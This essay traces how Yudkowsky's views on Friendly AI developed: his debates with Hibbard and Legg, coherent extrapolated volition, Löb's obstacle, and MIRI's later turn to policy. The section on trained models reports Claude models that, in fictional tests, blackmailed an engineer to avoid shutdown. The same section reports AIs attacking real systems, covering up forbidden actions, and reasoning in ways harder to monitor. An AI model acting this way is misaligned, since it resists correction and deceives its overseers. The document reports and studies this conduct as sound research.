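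Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed the dispute in 2006, after Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard thought it absurd that an AI able to take over the galaxy couldn't tell a smiley from a person. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that "The AI *is* the code", so nobody gives the AI its code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

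He had illustrated the problem with a story, possibly a legend, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all their photos correctly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from those photos.

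Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, but the training examples wouldn't settle whether it would count both as smiles, because they would contain no molecular smileys. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he counts the possibilities for a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a four-pixel image, which has 16 possible versions and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. If someone labels ten of these images, 2⁶ = 64 ways still fit the labels, and half of those count any given unlabeled image as a smile. Which of the 64 a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

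Hibbard answered Yudkowsky on 15 June 2006 that humans agree on classifications all the time, and that an AI would learn to agree with them if its reward depended on it. He had already revised his plan along these lines in 2004, so that the AI would keep learning to recognize happiness, with human agreement as the reward. He also said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two plans, since the new AI could manufacture tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" He added in 2008 that even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't be enough, because an AI whose goal was smiles could wire people's faces into permanent ones.

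Hibbard was right to expect that an intelligent AI would learn what people mean by "human" and "happy". But an AI can know how people classify things without using that classification to rank outcomes, and on this point Yudkowsky had the better argument. They also disagreed about how much assurance to ask for. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

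### Land mines and the Jaynes standard

For six years Yudkowsky had also known of no reason why his own design would fail. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compares proceeding on that basis with stepping on ground that may contain a land mine. Many arguments for taking the step sound clever until a mine explodes, but they have no effect on whether one is there. Yudkowsky concluded that only one rule could have saved his earlier self: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

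Not having seen a mine is evidence of safety only if you have searched in a way that would probably have found one. Yudkowsky had not understood minds well enough to know what to search for. The builders who told him "I do not know it cannot work" were treating the same kind of ignorance as permission. But the image assumes that standing still is safe. Someone running from a fire may have to risk the mine, and Shane Legg similarly objected that a more cautious project would probably lose the race to build AGI.

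*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* doesn't explain what would count as knowing positively. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) takes its standard from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Yudkowsky had seen probability theory as a useful tool, but Jaynes's book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* treats it as a set of laws. Jaynes would solve a problem by several legitimate methods and get the same answer each time, which Yudkowsky describes as "not an answer, but the answer". When other people got different answers, Jaynes would find the illegitimate step in their work.

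Each AGI builder Yudkowsky knew had a different idea for making an AI friendly, often one they thought up when he asked. From then on, he would not accept a design just because it seemed like a good idea. He had to understand it deeply enough to see that he could not do it any other way.

The puzzle that opens the post is a good example of what he meant by precision. A mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one of them is a boy. How likely is it that both are? Many people answer 1/3, because three of the four equally likely families (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl) include a boy, and one of those three has two. This is correct if you asked her whether at least one was a boy. But if she volunteered the remark, and had one of each, she might just as well have mentioned the girl. If she would mention the boy half the time, the probability is:

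P(two boys) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

In a puzzle Yudkowsky discussed, a mother says she has two children and at least one is a boy, and the question is how likely it is that both are boys. Someone defended the answer 1/3 because it avoids guessing what she would have said, which they considered too subjective. Yudkowsky replied that 1/3 also relies on a guess, that a mother with a boy and a girl would always mention the boy. Similarly, an AI whose values are left vague will still rank outcomes in some way, and if its designers don't know how, they are still making assumptions without knowing what they are.

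Both answers come from correct calculations, so formality alone doesn't help. Yudkowsky insists that being precise is "not at all the same thing as saying a thing formally". The equation in his 1997 argument was formal but not precise. In his message of 10 May 2003, he had described what precision would require for Friendly AI. Hibbard had complained that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined. Yudkowsky admitted this and said that a working theory, which he didn't yet have, would have to use only three kinds of terms: things that physically exist, sensory information available to the AI, and computations it knows how to perform.

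Probability theory may be a misleading model for this work. Goertzel pointed out that one of the main arguments for probability theory assumes that a reasoner reaches the same estimate by every route, which in practice takes unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that real minds can approximate the ideal. Goertzel answered that no theorem establishes which approximation is best when computing power is very limited. Nor has anyone shown that there is only one correct way to build a Friendly AI. The land-mine argument works without that claim, since it requires good reasons to think that a design is safe, and several designs could meet that requirement.

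### What trained models show

Companies train today's language models on huge amounts of text, and then with examples and rewards, rather than writing out a ranking of outcomes. This is closer to Hibbard's plan than to Yudkowsky's. The models understand vague instructions and ordinary moral words very well, as Hibbard expected. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

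*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the values that Anthropic trains into its Claude models carry over to new situations. Older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In a typical case, the model noted in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead, so knowing the concept didn't determine what it did.

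The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training text. The researchers then tried conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These were much less like the tests, but they worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader check for misbehavior.

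The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Sonnet 4 did the rewriting itself, so it was already better at recognizing what the constitution required than at acting on it. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

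These results give some support to both sides of the old dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the blackmail test, showed the tank problem again. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. But the advice and the stories did carry over, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a vague design gives no reason to expect good values. By the Jaynes standard, the methods are still only good ideas, because Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why they work and can't rule out situations in which Claude would still do serious harm.

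Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames recent incidents partly on Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey adds that one of the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes such behavior harder to catch.

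So far, developers who found a bad tendency in a model have been able to retrain it. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI too powerful for anyone to correct, and a method that depends on finding and fixing mistakes would be much less useful there.

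## What changed at the Singularity Institute

Before late 2002, Yudkowsky thought the Singularity Institute mainly lacked money. On 12 July 2001, he explained on a mailing list why he no longer wanted to build the AI as an open-source project. He wrote that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, and gave the example of Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. Nobody had built a general AI. He took this as a reason to use "a very tightly knit team", but not to wait.

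Later that month the Institute launched Flare, a programming language designed with seed AI in mind. According to a Wikipedia article on the Institute, which a blogger reposted under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), the Institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year later. It had decided that trying to solve AI by inventing a language showed "an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". The article reads as if a supporter wrote it, and its explanation may reflect hindsight. But if the timing is right, the Institute was already moving away from writing code by the summer of 2002, a few months before Yudkowsky says he stopped.

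### "I'm not ready to write code"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he avoided two tempting reactions when he saw what his old design would have done. One was to exclaim that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have flattered him when he needed humbling. The other was to point out that he had never had any code to run, but he had intended to write it, and that was bad enough. He concluded that he had to stop and say that he didn't know how to do this yet.

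Yudkowsky writes that, among people who want to build AGI, it is very hard to say you are not ready to write the code. They respect running code, and they give some credit to anyone ready to write it as soon as the funding arrives. If you say you are not ready, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". He thought his colleagues assumed that you either knew how to build an AGI or didn't and worked on something narrower. They didn't consider that someone might intend to build one, not know how, and be trying to find out.

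Ben Goertzel replied in the comments that this was just theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics do. Yudkowsky answered that the theorists he knew of no longer expected to code an AGI at the end of it. Other comments suggest that he was right about the status. One reader compared him to someone who spends a whole life thinking about the Great American Novel before writing it. (Another replied that this sounds a lot better if a bad novel could destroy the world.)

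He had also lost his best answer to skeptics. In November 2002 Hal Finney, a fellow member of a futurist mailing list, advised him to get a degree so that people would take him seriously. In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that only a working AI, not credentials, would win over the AI field. If he wasn't going to build one for years, he had nothing to show skeptics in place of a degree.

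It is harder to show that stopping cost the Institute money. Its main funders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, withdrew that same month, but they did so because of their own finances. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, wrote that his fellowship had paid $24,000 a year plus free housing, and that another donor had covered the next four months. He listed developing "as much specific Friendly AI theory as possible in advance" among the remaining work, without hinting that the plan had changed.

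### When did he change his mind?

These November messages fit awkwardly with Yudkowsky's chronology, because he doesn't sound as if he has just discovered that he must start again. On 7 November he was still sending people to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and the Institute's pages on seed AI. The next day he told the researcher Anders Sandberg that seed AI theory was "something I need to build an AI", and that he didn't mind if historians forgot him. He did care about Friendliness, and was worried that someone else would build an unfriendly AI first.

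*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the change to late 2002, but in the comments Yudkowsky says it came within four months of his finishing *Levels of Organization*. The draft of that chapter went online in April 2002, which would put the change no later than early August. He may have been counting from a later revision, or he may have misremembered, as he warned readers he might.

A LessWrong wiki page on Yudkowsky's coming of age puts the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. That may refer to a later stage, when he adopted Jaynes's standard. By May 2003 he was arguing against Hibbard in the new way. The commenter who placed the awakening about a year earlier was probably thinking of something else, since they recalled being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Yudkowsky took Friendliness seriously by then, but he still wanted to start coding.

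The best guess is that the change came between mid-November 2002 and spring 2003. This is only just compatible with "late 2002", and the change may have been less sudden than Yudkowsky remembers.

Messages on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, leave little doubt that the change happened. In February 2004, Keith Henson suggested that an AI making paperclips might start thinking about what paperclips are for, and switch to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" He added that anyone who wanted something else should not build a "paperclip optimization process".

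On 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky replied to Justin Corwin, who had written an essay about the economic impact of AI and expected early designs to be faulty and poorly optimized. Yudkowsky said he "used to think like that", until he understood that nobody would get a Friendly AI by accident. He now wanted to use only algorithms he understood well enough to know why they worked, and to fit them all into one complete theoretical framework. He missed the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem".

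He also told Corwin that being the best "counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". Four years later he made the same point in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, writing that nature had not been grading him on a curve. So he did not invent this lesson for the 2008 posts, even if he tidied up the story of how he learned it.

### What the Institute did next

The Institute still planned to build an AI. Its first bulletin, written by its new executive director and published in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), describes a software project to produce the world's first AGI. The architecture, a much more advanced version of the one in *Levels of Organization*, was supposedly almost finished. But the Friendliness theory still needed a lot of work, and the Institute would not start a project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the net result would be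 good for everyone.

On paper at least, the condition for starting had changed from having enough money to having a proof. The Institute seems to have expected the proof fairly soon, because it was already recruiting. It had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky, and wanted programmers who also knew cognitive science, some of whom might start work immediately. It was also looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts toward Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary". The largest gift in March and April had been $7,000.

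The Institute also still chose to work on AI rather than brain-computer interfaces. Emerson reprints an FAQ answer in which the Institute argues that AI will probably arrive first and that a small organization can do more to advance it. The Institute still gives accelerating the Singularity as one reason to work on AI. This seems inconsistent with Yudkowsky's view that a badly designed AI would kill everyone, though the page may have been out of date.

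### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the first major statement of the new aims, appeared that same month. It divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping an AI aimed at the same target while it rewrites itself, choosing a good target, and designing a framework for specifying targets that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky thought the last was the hardest.

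Yudkowsky complained that people preferred arguing about the choice of target because it was fun, and compared them to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before they have any prospect of winning. He argued that building an AI that wipes out humanity would take much less understanding than building a Friendly one. Someone could try out designs until a few worked, without knowing why, and tack them together. Faster computers would help with this trial and error but not with building Friendly AI.

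Even so, the essay is mostly about what goal the AI should have. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A and his "volition" is B, and that a helpful AI should pay attention to his volition. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on those wishes only where they agree.

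A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI should also be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If its predictions become too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem for a programmer or shut itself down.

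In the proposal, as in the 1997 design, the AI has to discover a goal that its programmers can't state. But the new AI looks for it by studying human minds, and if it can't find a coherent wish there, it is supposed to stop instead of gathering resources forever.

By Yudkowsky's own standard, however, this was not yet a design. He called his definition "poetic" and his measures of uncertainty "ad hoc", and he described the central computation as the AI doing "something complicated". He joked that the essay would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that it had taken two days. In 2008 one reader asked whether such an AI would please the luddites or the technophiles. Another replied that people disagree largely because they lack information and grew up in different cultures, so their extrapolated wishes might be similar. Carlsmith later complained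 that nobody had defended this hypothesis.

### Can an AI trust its successor?

In 2004 Yudkowsky called the problem of keeping an AI's target fixed "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but it turned out to be difficult. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he describes his new work as extending probability theory and decision theory to systems that modify themselves. He and his colleagues still had not solved this problem years later.

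Yudkowsky wanted to avoid "probabilistic self-modification" because an AI that improves itself may rewrite its code many times. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, and nothing repairs the errors, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After 10,000 rewrites it is about 1 in 22,000. Each rewrite therefore has to be almost certain to preserve the goal, and the obvious way to ensure that is a mathematical proof.

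Suppose, then, that an AI acts only when it can prove in some formal system T that the action is safe, and that it wants to replace itself with a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check in advance everything the successor will do. So it needs to know in general that whatever T proves is true. That is, for every statement P, it has to prove "if T proves P, then P". But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says:

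If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

If T could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 1 = 2. A consistent T can't prove its own reliability in this way, so the AI has no proof that it can rely on its successor's proofs. The AI could switch to a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each new version could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

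### Legg's objection

Shane Legg thought the order of work was wrong. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he understood the plan as first finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then building a powerful AGI. He wrote that anyone who works on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss something important. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so others would build one before a team that waited for a solution.

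Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness problems are AGI problems with the unstable solutions ruled out. He wrote that "Do the right thing" is not a module added to an AI, "it is the AI". He also thought that nobody could see how hard the problem was until they stopped looking at their rivals. Legg said this didn't change his point, which was that one small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, and was unlikely to affect the future if it came second. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. If one of them was going to build a superintelligence, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

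Vladimir Nesov, another reader, answered with a comparison that Yudkowsky praised. If you know the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key, finding 10 more at the last minute doesn't help unless you find the other 40 too, and those 40 have 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. Nesov was willing to launch a design with a 1% chance of success if doom was otherwise nearly certain, but he thought even 1% would take real understanding.

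The comparison works only if safety is nearly all or nothing, and neither side had much evidence about that. Legg's prediction about the race has held up better than Yudkowsky's hopes. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone clever enough to build an AGI would also be clever enough to see the danger and slow down, calling this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs". One reader pointed out that intelligent people may care less about risks to others, as oil executives seem to, or may work for institutions that push them to continue. Companies that didn't wait for a theory of Friendliness, including Legg's DeepMind, built the most capable systems.

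### From mathematics to politics

The Institute never began coding its AI. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked the Institute to list everything it was doing, the answer included a planned panel of experts on confusing subjects such as nutrition, and two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post in a series on the Institute's strategy, still treats a future development team as key to the plan, though its author doubted that this was obviously the right path.

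Another post, *What is missing for the SIAI to actually start working*, says the biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build an AI. It compares making one friendly to trying to get a computer to play chess before anyone knew how to make a computer. This concedes a good deal to Legg. The post proposes defining the open problems in decision theory, metaethics and other fields so that academics could work on them.

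After the Institute became MIRI in 2013, it concentrated on this kind of mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is probably its best-known result. It describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but the method is far too slow to use in practice. In its 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

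In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and it had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time without such a halt. The announcement links to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Yudkowsky, who had decided in 2002 that he was not ready to build a superintelligence, by then wanted governments to stop anyone from building one. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for an international ban to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

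### What do the early errors say about the later forecasts?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people who defer to Yudkowsky's warnings should take into account how wrong he had been before. Around 2000, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity, and had thought that his small team might build a transhuman AI at about the same time.

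The awakening changed Yudkowsky's views about an AI's goals much more than his views about how quickly it would improve. This is true even though he has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In his December 2004 message to Corwin, he dismissed gradual AI development as "a nice fantasy of slow, relatively safe transcendence". He expected an AI that reached a certain threshold to improve itself abruptly.

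Garfinkel's criticism is strongest here. In a later clarification of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he says it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of such a fast take-off, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower one. Some readers changed their minds when other people published such arguments. He doesn't claim there is now a consensus against fast take-off.

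He conceded more on coherence theorems. He had included Yudkowsky's use of them in his case, but after comments from Rohin Shah and Oliver Habryka, he accepted that it could be read more favorably and said he would add caveats or remove the example.

In 2008, a reader called Cormac had asked Yudkowsky much the same question in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wanted to know how far Yudkowsky's past failures had affected his confidence in his current thinking. Yudkowsky answered that confidence and doubt both come easily. He said his failures had "drastically affected the standards to which I hold an AI idea", and had so far kept him from writing code. That is a good answer about designs, but it doesn't tell anyone how far to trust his forecasts, which he could make without meeting the same standard.
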